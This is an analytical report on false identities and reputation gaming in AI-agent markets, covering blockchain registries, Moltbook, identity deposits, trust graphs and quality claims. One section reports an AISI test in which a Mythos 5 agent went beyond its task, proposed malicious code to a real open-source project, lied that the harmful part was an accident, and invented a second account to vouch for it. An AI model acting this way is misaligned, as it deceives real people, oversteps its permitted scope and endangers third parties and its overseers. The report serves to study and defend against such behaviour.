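Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next revision of the standard. The first is a common test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. The second is a list that fixes the unit and range of every tag. The third is for the registry to replace the plain average with a median or a similar statistic and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. The other three are to tie each review to a verifiable payment or task, to make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, and to cap the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder or a proven identity.

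Limits on scores would rule out the 240-point review, but an owner with enough wallets could still write more than half of the reviews and so control the median. Proof of payment would help only if the registry checked it. At present a reviewer can write anything in that field, and on Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 reviews that claimed a payment. Even a genuine payment proves little if one owner holds both the paying and receiving wallets. The proposal to make influence costly therefore seems to matter most.

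A cap for each funder has the same weakness as the detection rule. Thousands of honest clients who bought their coins at one large exchange could share the influence of a single reviewer, while a careful attacker would avoid the cap by funding its wallets from separate sources. Xiong and colleagues neither built nor tested these fixes. They suggest that future work test the fixes against attackers who adapt and measure how the fixes affect new agents.

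A related weakness would remain even if every review were honest. An agent's identity on ERC-8004 is a token, and Ethereum specifies that its owner can transfer it to somebody else. The reviews stay attached to the agent's number, so B's owner could buy an established identity instead of inventing clients for a new one.

There is no sign yet of a revision that adopts the six recommendations. In a blog post, Giri (2026) described the specification as still a draft in spring 2026, with the validation registry under active revision, although the contracts already running on the main network were final. Xiong and colleagues showed their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and took its comments into account, but still address their advice to future revisions. A separate draft, *ERC-8259*, lists large-scale creation of Sybil agents among the risks it is meant to address. It proposes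 its own registries for identity, reputation and threat warnings rather than amending ERC-8004.

### Eighty-eight agents per owner on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment, vote and collect a reputation score called karma. In early 2026 it advertised 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes how the firm's researchers found on 31 January that anyone could read and change the site's database. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast one person could register agents, and it could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Moltbook's developers secured the database within hours of the first warning.

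This is better evidence about ownership than the wallet data, because the site's own records linked agents to owners. But an owner in the database is an account, and one person may hold several, so the number of people could be lower than 17,000. Wiz reports only the average of 88 agents per owner, which doesn't show whether agents were spread evenly or a few owners ran most of them.

Fortune (2026) called the site "mostly a hall of mirrors" and concluded from the analysis that the vast majority of its agents were not autonomous. The ratio alone cannot support that conclusion, because an owner could let 88 agents run by themselves or write every post of a single agent by hand. Wiz showed that people could post as agents but did not measure how many posts people wrote.

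An owner can have legitimate reasons to run many agents. The retailer might have one agent for customer records, another for invoices and dozens more for its shops, and keeping them separate limits what each can access. An owner may also register agents on behalf of others. Xiong and colleagues found an account on Base, associated with a platform called Nookplot, that received 6,975 new identities and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. From the registrations alone, this would have looked like one owner with thousands of false names.

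An owner's 88 agents can all answer customers' questions without deceiving anyone, but they do harm when they all vote for the same post or review the same data cleaner. Moltbook's votes and karma made this possible, but Wiz did not report how often owners did it. Wiz thought the ratio reflected an early stage of development "rather than a flaw". That seems a fair comment on the owners' intentions, but it is too generous to Moltbook, which published its number of agents as a measure of its size.

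The leak also created the opposite problem, in which several people could act under one name. The database contained the secret tokens agents used to log in, so anyone who found them could have posted as any agent on the site. While the database was open, even a reader with a correct list of owners could not have known who wrote a given post. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats weak verification and poor key management as a joint cause of ambiguous identities.

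### An agent that invented its own reviewer

In the cases described so far, a person or company presumably decided to create the extra identities. In July 2026, an agent did so without any instruction to deceive, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute asked seven models to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on two simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 unsanctioned acts AISI counted, 17 came from Mythos 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, makes available only to selected users, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The acts occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1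 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough because most of the acts belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious act, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source software project would lead it to its target in the test, and proposed a change to the project's code that contained malicious software. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the change was malicious. The agent altered the code, said the dangerous part was an accident and kept pressing for approval. A second account, created by the same agent as the first, then joined the discussion, claimed to be a user of the software, and said it had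 reviewed the change and found it helpful.

Demir, who did not know that he was arguing with an AI, told Reuters that he had begun to doubt his own conclusion, which was correct. Two identities were enough to have this effect, even though no voting rule or reputation score was involved. The second account influenced him because people give weight to an opinion that seems to come from somebody with no stake in the matter. In the retailer's market, B could do the same by delivering its file with a favourable report from a "checker" that it had invented.

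AISI controlled the agent and did not want it to do any of this. An honest owner can therefore end up with Sybil identities it never ordered and does not know about. A background check on B's owner would not protect A against that.

The attack failed because people examined the code itself. Demir ran it in an isolated environment, with some help from another AI model, and confirmed that it was harmful, and the maintainer then rejected it. AISI separately noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when an alert told its security staff that unusual data was leaving a test machine. They ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

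The conditions were unusual, and AISI warns against reading too much into a few events. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but this cannot fully explain the behavior because some agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar conduct outside tests.

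Whether the agent meant to deceive real people is harder to establish. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent thought the website was probably genuine, yet seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on both the model's part in the incident and the faults of the test. The technical study behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often argued that its targets were simulated, but for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, which weakens the excuse that it was merely confused. The researchers found similar results in models from other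 developers, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the recorded run from a certain point and let the model continue. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The comparison suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. The 83% rate does not mean that Mythos 5 would behave this way in most jobs, because every replay began partway through the original agent's failing attempt at a hacking task.

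AISI also announced plans for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident. METR does not appear to have published any findings on it by late October 2026. It has agreed with Anthropic to investigate four other incidents, in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests built by a different partner.

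## Making false identities costly or traceable

B's owner can post forty false reviews on Base for about 11 cents. A market can make this harder by charging for each identity, tying each agent to an owner, giving weight only to agents that trusted parties vouch for, or counting owners instead of agents.

### Fees and registration deposits

Charging for identities requires the least information, because the registry's software only has to check that a newcomer has paid, not who they are. The charge can be a nonrefundable fee or a registration deposit, which the owner gets back when they give up the identity.

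*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a market on a public blockchain in which each agent must lock 1,000 units, worth about $2.50 in the prototype. Fifty identities would lock 50,000 units, or about $125. The owner gets this money back when removing the agents from the registry, provided they have no unfinished jobs, so the real cost is the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At an annual return of 5%, that is about $6.25 for a year or 12 cents for a week.

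An attack pays if its expected profit exceeds

n × (F + D × r × t),

where n is the number of identities, F the fee and D the deposit for each, r the yearly return on money and t the time in years. Suppose B's owner needs forty false clients for a month to win the retailer's job, and can then sell the customer list for $500. The table assumes a return of 5% and no fee.

| Deposit per identity | Money locked for 40 identities | Cost of locking it for a month |
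|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $100 | $0.42 |
| $10 | $400 | $1.67 |
| $3,000 | $120,000 | $500 |

The $10 deposit follows Ruan and Zhang's rule of thumb for real use, 10% of the job's value. Only the $3,000 deposit removes the profit, but it would require every honest data cleaner to lock up $3,000 to compete for a $100 job. A $12.50 fee would cost the attacker as much as the $3,000 deposit. It would be easier on honest agents that stay, since the deposit would cost them $150 a year in lost interest.

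Ruan and Zhang's figures for larger jobs overstate how well the deposit deters attackers. For a job worth $100,000, each identity would lock $10,000, and they put the cost of an attack with ten identities at about $100,000. But that money is only locked, and an attacker who recovers it after a day has lost about $14 in interest. Ruan and Zhang use the same reasoning for honest agents, noting that a stake of $376,259 on a single task costs only about $52 a day, and the reasoning applies equally to attackers. The full deposit deters an attacker only if someone can prove a breach and confiscate the money, as with a performance bond.

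A returnable deposit still limits how many identities an owner can hold at once, because someone with $1,000 can cover only a hundred deposits of $10. It does little against whitewashing, since the owner can withdraw the deposit from the old identity and use it for a new one.

*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a theoretical study of systems in which members earn tokens by working for one another, concludes that a modest cost per identity will often stop members from creating extra ones, because few members of a well-tuned system are short of chances to earn. That argument assumes people want extra identities to get more work, so it doesn't extend to someone who needs them for a single $500 theft.

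An identity may also cost less than its official price, because one purchase can support several identities. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculated this effect for phone checks on Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, while a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. Each account also needed an e-mail address and a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out), which together cost about half a cent. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with a separate code for each, but between $2.02 and $5.38 with twelve shared SIM cards.

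Raising the price of codes would have hurt only honest users, because the attacker was buying SIM cards. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better. If a card costs 42 cents, a limit of three removes the attacker's saving, because three codes cost as much as one card. If a card costs 14 cents, the limit has to be one. These prices are too old to show what an identity costs today, but the same comparison works for any registry that charges for something owners can share.

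A one-time charge also deters less the longer an identity is used. If an identity costs K to create and its owner uses it for T months, the average cost is only K/T a month. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a new calculation in every period to keep each identity active. At the start of each period, the system publishes a new random number. The owner combines it with the identity's key and the period number, performs a calculation on the result, and submits the answer by a common deadline. Nobody can start early, because the random number is new, and one answer cannot serve two identities, because their keys differ. The steps of the calculation must run one after another, so extra processors don't speed it up. In tests, one processor core kept one identity active per period, compared with about 80,000 when the system required only a signed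 message.

This narrows the gap between rich and poor owners that undermines ordinary computational puzzles. Fast processors have a 2- to 8-fold advantage over the slowest machine the system supports, whereas special hardware can solve ordinary puzzles thousands or millions of times faster. But the scheme would do little to deter B's owner. Forty identities would need 5 to 20 fast processors for a few seconds in each period, and Maleki and colleagues put the cost at less than a cent per identity per month. The scheme is more useful against someone trying to flood a large market, since 100,000 identities would need at least 12,500 such processors running at once.

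### Tying an agent to an owner

If a market can identify B's owner, it can connect B's bad record to the owner's next agent. A decentralised identifier does not reveal the owner. An agent derives it from its own cryptographic key, so no central office has to issue it, and B's owner can create as many as they like. The link to an owner has to come from a credential, a signed statement by an institution that has checked who the owner is.

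*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that combines several such checks. An approved institution verifies that the owner is a real person and issues a credential. The owner then registers on a blockchain with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so the owner's name stays private. The owner can register agents under that entry, and anyone can look up which agents belong to it. A biometric check ensures that only the owner can operate an agent. When one agent contacts another, the agent contacted must also prove that it is running the program its owner registered.

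With such a system, A could find out that B and its five rival bidders share an owner without learning the owner's name. The owner would need six verified people to look like six parties. The biometric check protects an owner from strangers who try to take over the agent, but it can't stop an owner who willingly operates the agent for a criminal.

An identity system can prevent impersonation and still allow any number of false identities. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) prove a "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" theorem in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, but it covers only impersonation. To pass as agent D, agent B must either forge D's signature, which the cryptography makes practically impossible, or sign with its own key, which the registry lists as B's. The theorem does not rule out B's owner registering forty new, valid keys.

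Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on network fees for registration, which they expect to make mass creation of identities prohibitively expensive. ERC-8004 users also paid network fees, yet most of the agents they registered seem to be placeholders, which gives little reason to be confident that fees will prevent mass creation.

Some proposals would identify an agent by the model it runs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests model fingerprints, which are numbers computed from a model's weights, as one possible way to tell agents apart. Fingerprints seem poorly suited to counting agents. As Ramil and colleagues point out, two agents built from the same release share a fingerprint, so honest agents with different owners would look like one agent. B's owner could also change a few weights to get a new fingerprint.

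*SAGA* (2025), a security design for agents, deals with agents that multiply without their owner's knowledge. Only users can register agents with its central provider, so if an agent copies itself, the copy has to use the original's identity and keys. In a market with this rule, an agent like the one in AISI's test could not have registered a second identity to support its own work. However, requiring a separate registration for each agent does not by itself limit how many a user may register.

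Proof of personhood is meant to limit false identities by giving each human at most one credential. Some schemes use biometrics, and others hold "pseudonym parties", where everyone has to appear in person at the same time. *Toward Web 4.0* argues that these methods don't transfer to AI agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to copy. Reid and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the credential to a human and tying that person's agents to it.

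An attacker can still hire people, and loose rules make this cheaper. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) considers a scheme in which each identity must attend only half of its meetings, so one hired person can maintain two identities by alternating between them. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes short tasks with a time limit. An attacker with m people who can each finish h tasks per period can keep at most m × h identities active. If each person can finish ten tasks, B's owner needs four people for its forty false clients and must hire them again every period. The scheme works only as long as machines cannot do the tasks, which becomes harder to ensure as AI models improve.

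Proof of personhood also works poorly for companies. The retailer is a firm, so the market would have to check a company register instead. One person can control several companies, and to detect this the market would need to know who controls each one.

Even when a market can identify the owner, A may not get its money back. Ramil and colleagues concede that their framework can prove who is liable but can make that person pay only from money locked in advance. Otherwise, A would have to go to court, which is rarely worth it for a $100 job.

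### Trust graphs

Without verified owners, A can still look at whom its trusted parties trust. EigenTrust, a method that Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, scores agents much as PageRank ranks web pages. To stop false identities from raising their scores by praising one another, it starts from a few pre-trusted agents, called seeds, and returns a fixed share a of all trust to them in every round. An agent's new score is

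(1 − a) × (trust it receives from other agents) + a × (its share of the seeds' trust).

Suppose that all the seeds are honest, that honest agents give a fraction e of their trust to false identities, and that the false identities give none back. If S is the share of all trust that the false identities hold, then in each round they keep (1 − a)S and gain (1 − a)e(1 − S). S stops changing when

S = (1 − a)e ÷ (a + (1 − a)e).

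With a = 0.2, the false identities end up with about 4% of all trust if honest agents give them 1% of theirs, about 29% if honest agents give them 10%, and about 44% if honest agents give them 20%.

The number of false identities doesn't appear in the formula, so B's owner can't increase its total trust by inventing more of them. The owner can still concentrate that trust in B. If B receives all the outside trust and exchanges praise with one helper, B holds slightly more than half of the owner's total. In a market of 1,000 agents, if the owner's total is 4%, B's score would be about twenty times the average.

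SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, accepts or rejects identities instead of ranking them. Each member traces a long route through the network by following links according to fixed rules, and accepts another identity if their routes cross. The routes of honest members cross often because they run through the same well-connected region. A route that starts among false identities can reach that region only through a link between a false identity and an honest member. The number of false identities that an honest member accepts is therefore limited to roughly the number of such links times the length of a route, however many identities the owner creates.

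As Maleki and colleagues note, SybilGuard and its successors depend on there being few trust links between honest and false identities. This is plausible when a link stands for friendship, because befriending hundreds of strangers takes a lot of effort. Between trading agents, a link may mean only that one did a job and the other was satisfied. If B's owner does one cheap job properly for each of 200 honest agents, it gains 200 links. A needs both methods when agents readily hire strangers, but that is also when they are weaker.

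Giving more weight to links that reflect good work may limit the influence of false agents. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated five to ten false agents that repeatedly called one another to look popular. A ranking based on usage alone gave them more weight than any other method tested, while one that also included competence, cost, delay and risk gave them much less. But the false agents in the simulation were slightly slower and riskier than average, which helped the second ranking mark them down. An owner whose agents did decent work until the fraud would be harder to catch.

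The scheme in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) also heavily penalizes any agent, other than a seed, whose endorsements come from fewer than three separate fields of business. Both parties must sign the record of each job, which prevents B's owner from inventing a job with someone else's agent. The owner can still invent jobs with its own false clients, because it holds their keys and can sign for both sides. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and how well they work under attack remains an open question.

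### Counting owners instead of agents

A market with records of which agents share an owner can limit each owner's influence, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for ERC-8004. The market's software would apply the limit. To get another vote, an attacker would then have to pay for another verified owner rather than another key.

This would weaken several of the attacks described earlier. If the market counts B's forty false five-star reviews as one, B's average rises from 3 to about 3.2 instead of 4.6. If the records show that the reviews come from B's owner, the market can ignore them. When A sends the same look-up to three delegates, it can require that each have a different owner.

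In the auction for the two halves of the job, the market would treat X and Y as one bidder, so their owner would lose $20 instead of making $80.

The records help against whitewashing too. In the design of *Trust Without Trusting*, violations stay with the owner when it registers a new agent.

The limit should apply to each owner's influence rather than to the number of agents, since honest owners may need several. The market also needs to identify each agent's final owner, or it would treat the thousands of people who received identities through a platform such as Nookplot as one party. Such a limit cannot stop two real owners from agreeing to praise each other's agents.

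A market that cannot identify owners can tie influence to money instead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, gives the example of Kleros, a service that settles disputes with jurors. A juror's chance of selection depends on how much money they have staked, so an owner gains no influence by splitting $1,000 among ten names. The drawback is that an owner who stakes $10,000 has ten times as much influence as one who stakes $1,000.

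### Objections to identifying owners

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, met in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes identifying agents as a recurring theme of the meeting. Privacy was one of the concerns, and participants in one session discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. Flanagan argues that what a service needs to know depends on its purpose. Deciding who is liable for a loss may require tracing the parties involved, but a service can check that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave it.

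She is especially worried that services could use agents' identifiers to link a person's activities in different places. An agent's instructions can reveal more than a list of visited websites. Her example is a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. Businesses have a similar problem. If all the retailer's agents point to the same owner, a competitor may be able to work out which suppliers the retailer uses.

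Zero-knowledge proofs partly address this objection because the owner doesn't have to publish a name. But in Lin and colleagues' system, the public record still shows which agents share an owner, so anyone who identifies the owner of one agent knows who owns the others. A more private system could give each owner one pseudonym per market. A could then count owners within its market, but nobody could match them across markets by pseudonym. However, an owner expelled from one market could start with a clean record in another.

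Strict checks can also exclude honest people who lack the necessary documents, cannot attend a meeting, or cannot afford a deposit. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the large task stakes they propose may concentrate work among well-funded operators. A market could let newcomers choose between a deposit and a verified identity, but attackers would have the same choice. Maleki and colleagues assume that an attacker will use the cheapest combination available, so adding an option can lower the cost of an attack but cannot raise it. The market could offer only small jobs to newcomers who choose the easier option, but this would also restrict honest newcomers.

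Rented credentials weaken owner binding because a criminal can pay someone else to register. The lender remains liable, which should discourage people with something to lose but may not discourage someone who has no savings and lives in another country. The rent becomes the price of an identity. Renting forty credentials to obtain a $500 customer list would cost B's owner $800 at $20 each, which is a loss, but only $200 at $5 each, which leaves a profit.

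Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over the market. An issuer could refuse a competitor, withdraw an honest agent's credential, or create false owners itself. The people who choose the seeds for a trust graph have similar power, since agents that the seeds cannot reach get no score. *Toward Web 4.0* warns against centralising trust in a single registrar for agents. With several issuers, an agent refused by one can apply to another, but B's owner can also collect a credential from each and pose as several people. To prevent this, the issuers would have to compare their records, which would make it easier to track the people behind the agents.

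## Choosing a delegate when quality claims may be false

Even if A had proof that B and its five rivals have six different owners, A would not know which of them cleans records well, because each wrote its own description and wants the job.

### Why weak delegates drive out good ones

Suppose a careful clean is worth $120 to the retailer and a careless one $60. Half the agents in the market are careful, but all of them call themselves careful. A cannot tell them apart, so it should pay no more than the average value, $90. If careful work costs $95, careful agents would lose money at that price, so they leave. A then faces only careless agents and should pay no more than $60. This is adverse selection, and careless agents have the most reason to make the false claims that cause it. If A believed the descriptions, a careless agent could raise its price by $60 by calling itself careful, while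 a careful agent would gain nothing by exaggerating.

The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 as a market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. An A2A card lists a skill, but it has no field for how often the agent gets the result right or what evidence supports the claim. Mittal proves that free, unverified descriptions cannot separate good agents from bad ones, because a bad agent will copy whatever wording wins the best offers. Under the paper's assumptions, owners therefore don't pay for better AI models, since they would earn nothing extra by doing so.

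A description can be false without being a lie. Language models judge their own competence poorly, so B may sincerely report a skill it lacks. B's owner may also replace the model behind B with a cheaper one and leave the description unchanged.

Language models don't follow the theory closely. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents played experts and customers in markets where customers cannot judge the service they receive. When the agents traded once, many markets broke down, often because the experts' prices would have left customers worse off on average. Over repeated rounds, the experts cut their prices and the customers returned, even though the experts still had reasons to cheat. A busy market is therefore weak evidence that buyers can recognise good sellers.

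### The provenance paradox

A claimed score comes from the delegate, while an attested score comes from someone else who has tested the delegate and signed the result. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) found that choosing the delegate with the highest claimed score can give worse results than choosing at random, and called this the provenance paradox.

Choosing the agent with the highest claim does worse than choosing at random only if that agent is below average. For example, five agents correct 95%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 50% of addresses. The first four report their true figures, and the worst claims 98%. If A picks at random, it gets 73% on average, because the worst agent receives only a fifth of the jobs. If A picks the highest claim, the worst agent receives every job and A gets 50%. If only the 85% agent lied and claimed 98%, A would get 85%.

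Prakash simulated ten delegates with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three added between 0.35 and 0.45 to theirs, which gave them the highest claims in the group. Prakash tested each selection method on 100 tasks, where each result was the chosen delegate's true quality plus a little random noise. Prakash then ran a smaller test with real Claude models.

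| Method of choosing | Simulated delegates (scale 0 to 1) | Claude models (scale 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest claimed score | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 | 9.30 |

The simulation used the delegate's true quality as its "attested" score, so the 0.95 shows what A could achieve with a perfect test. A real tester would make mistakes, and Prakash did not build a testing service. The paper reports an effect size (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 9.51 for choosing by attested score over choosing at random, but its own averages and spreads imply about 2.2. The 9.51 fits the comparison with claimed scores much better.

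The result also depends on how many delegates lie and how much they exaggerate. Prakash tried 36 configurations, with 10% to 70% of delegates dishonest, three sizes of exaggeration, and groups of 5, 10 and 20. Choosing by claimed scores did worse than random choice in 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of delegates lied and exaggerated by a medium or large amount. In other configurations it could beat random choice, but it never matched choosing by attested scores. The abstract's claim that the paradox "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present" is too strong for these results.

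The test with real models used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. Prakash assigned the restricted copy a claimed quality of 0.95, against 0.85 for Sonnet and 0.80 for the ordinary Haiku, so choosing by claims always selected the restricted copy. The loss was 0.4 points, but the test had only ten reasoning tasks, and Sonnet judged the answers although it was also a candidate. Attested choice always selected Sonnet but only tied with random choice. The near-optimal result comes only from the simulation.

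Neither test can show how often owners lie, because Prakash decided who lied. The simulation also made the liars weak. If scores cannot exceed 1, a delegate that overstates its quality by at least 0.35 has a true quality of at most 0.65, which is below the 0.68 that random choice achieved. Adverse selection is a reason to expect weaker agents to exaggerate more, but these experiments assume that pattern rather than measure it. They do show that when a market ranks delegates by their claims, a few that lie can get all the work.

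### How an honest record misleads

A could ignore what B claims and look only at what B has done. Suppose B has completed 20 jobs worth $5 each, all for real clients and all successfully. A common way to estimate its reliability starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the first job. After s successes in n jobs, the estimate is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

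For B this is 21/22, or about 95%. A pays B $1,000 in advance for a job, and B keeps the money and delivers nothing.

Every entry in B's record was true, but the formula failed because it assumes that each job has the same independent chance of failure. That assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes but not for an owner who chooses when to fail. With a 1-in-22 chance of failure, A would expect to lose about $45 on a $1,000 job. If B's owner had been waiting for a job of this size, A's expected loss was the full $1,000.

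Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the owner's choice. A good score with a long history behind it attracts more valuable work, which increases both the income an agent would lose by cheating and the amount it can take. Cheating pays if

the amount it can take now > the future profit it loses by damaging its record + the direct cost of recovering.

Suppose B's record brings in $40 a month more profit than a new name would, a new name needs six months to catch up, and registering it costs $10. Cheating then costs B's owner about $250, so it pays on a $1,000 job but not on a $5 one. If catching up took three years, cheating would cost $1,450, and B's owner would do better to finish the $1,000 job. A therefore needs to know how much B's name is worth to its owner as well as how often B has succeeded.

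An agent can also use a good record to sway a vote. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining the answers of several agents, is designed to counter an attacker that answers honestly until its reputation is high and then submits a wrong answer. In its example, three of ten agents have high reputations and agree on a wrong answer. If each of the three carries more than 7/3 times the weight of each of the others, they outvote the seven that are right. MiniRep therefore also assesses the quality and risk of the current answers, so past reputation alone does not decide the outcome.

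### Separate scores for separate skills

A could judge B only by its record in the skill the job requires. Xia and Wang measured the possible benefit using published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps such as payments and music. The single best agent averaged 0.743 over 168 tasks, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.01. These figures may overstate the benefit, because Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the best agents and to score them.

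A market that fills gaps in these scores with evidence from related skills is open to the attack described earlier. In Xia and Wang's test, an attacker used a perfect record in note-taking to win phone tasks that it could not do. Attestation would not stop this, because the note-taking record is genuine. Using the measured correlation between the two skills to decide how much evidence to borrow did not help either, because honest agents that are good at one are usually good at the other.

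Refusing to borrow evidence from other jobs for agents with no phone record worked until the attacker failed one phone job and then completed 64 note-taking jobs. The borrowing weight was 0.1, so the 64 successes counted as 6.4 phone successes against one failure. After two failed phone jobs, 64 note-taking jobs were no longer enough. Real clients would pay for the note-taking, so the attacker might even make a profit while preparing the fraud.

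Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated 100 agents working on five topics. The attackers did good work in code generation and praised one another, then did bad work in security reviews of code. The attack succeeded 37.6% of the time when the market used one overall score, compared with 21.8% when clients chose at random. Separate scores for each topic stopped the attackers from carrying their reputation into security reviews and reduced the success rate to 21.6%, about the same as when clients chose at random.

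Zhang and colleagues' own method reduced the rate to 2.9%, mainly because it confiscated a deposit when someone proved fraud. Without confiscation, the rate was 33.3%. The simulation assumed that proof was available. The method also wrongly flagged 55% of honest agents. The researchers accept that the method is not ready for use.

*TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a list of numbers that reflects its standing across topics. In its tests, four kinds of attack reduced the accuracy of the top five recommendations by at most four percentage points. That is encouraging for routine work, but an average over many recommendations is a poor guide to the risk on one unusually valuable job.

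### Ranking by usage or by competence

Popularity is another possible guide, since other clients may know something that A doesn't. AgentRank-UC, the ranking method in *Internet 3.0*, combines usage with competence. Clients report how often they hired each agent, how often it succeeded, and the quality, delay, cost and risk of its work. The method computes a usage score x and a competence score y, each in the manner of PageRank, and ranks agents by

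x^p × y^(1−p),

where p is between 0 and 1. At p = 1 only usage counts, and at p = 0 only competence does. The multiplication penalises lopsided agents. With p = ½, an agent with 16 points for usage and 1 for competence gets 4, while an agent with 5 points for each gets 5. An ordinary average would put the first agent ahead, by 8.5 to 5.

The simulated market contained popular but mediocre agents and little-known specialists, as well as the false agents described earlier. The table shows the average true competence of the ten highest-ranked agents, excluding the false ones, and the false agents' share of the total ranking score.

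| Ranking method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Share going to false agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage alone | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 11–12% |
| Competence alone | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 8–9% |
| Plain success rate | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 6–7% |

AgentRank-UC beat ranking by usage alone on every task, but ranking by competence alone did better on two of the three and gave the false agents less weight. The plain success rate did best. *Internet 3.0* attributes this to the artificial setting, in which outcomes were plentiful and an agent performed equally well for every client. Real reports would be scarcer and less reliable, so usage might add useful information, but this comparison does not show this.

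The simulation also had no agent that built up a good record in order to cheat. The closest test reduced the competence of one popular agent partway through. That agent fell in the ranking sooner when reports lost half their weight every 4 rounds rather than every 16. Discounting old reports faster would help A notice that B's owner had switched to a cheaper model, but it would not prevent a one-time theft, which is over before anyone can report it.

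### Tests, trials and limits on trust

Mittal shows that a test can separate good agents from bad ones when good agents find it worth taking and bad agents would have to spend more on faking a pass than the pass would earn them. In the earlier example, a careless agent gains up to $60 a job when clients think it is careful. If one certificate helps it win 100 jobs, faking the certificate must cost more than $6,000.

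A third-party test can be thorough because many clients share its cost. But A must trust the tester, who may take a bribe or choose questions that suit B. Mittal proposes that testers publish signed transcripts that others can reproduce, and that certificates expire after a set time or when the agent's model changes. Repeating a test exposes invented results but not a biased choice of questions, and nobody can repeat a test whose questions are secret. A also cannot see B's model, so it may not learn that it has changed.

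A trial task is cheaper for a single job. A could send each candidate 20 records whose correct addresses it already knows, perhaps from recent deliveries, and require at least 17 right answers. At five cents a record, this costs $1 per candidate. An agent that is right 92% of the time would pass about 93% of trials, and one that is right 55% of the time would pass about 0.5%.

Those odds assume that the candidate does the trial itself. A weak agent could buy 20 correct answers from C for about a dollar, win the job, and then invent the remaining addresses. To make buying the answers cost more than $60, A would need over 1,200 trial records, more than half the size of the real job. A candidate that passes on its own ability may also cheat later. Trials therefore detect incompetence much better than they detect dishonesty.

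Weighting scores by job value reduces the credit B gets for its $5 jobs. For a $1,000 job, A could count B's $100 of completed work as a tenth of a success. The estimate becomes (0.1 + 1) ÷ (0.1 + 2), or 52%, barely above the 50% for an agent with no record. B would need $20,000 of successful work to reach 21/22. The weighting is easy to calculate, but it shuts out good agents that have only done small jobs. It also gives false clients more influence, since B's owner could fake the $20,000 by passing the same $1,000 between its own accounts 20 times.

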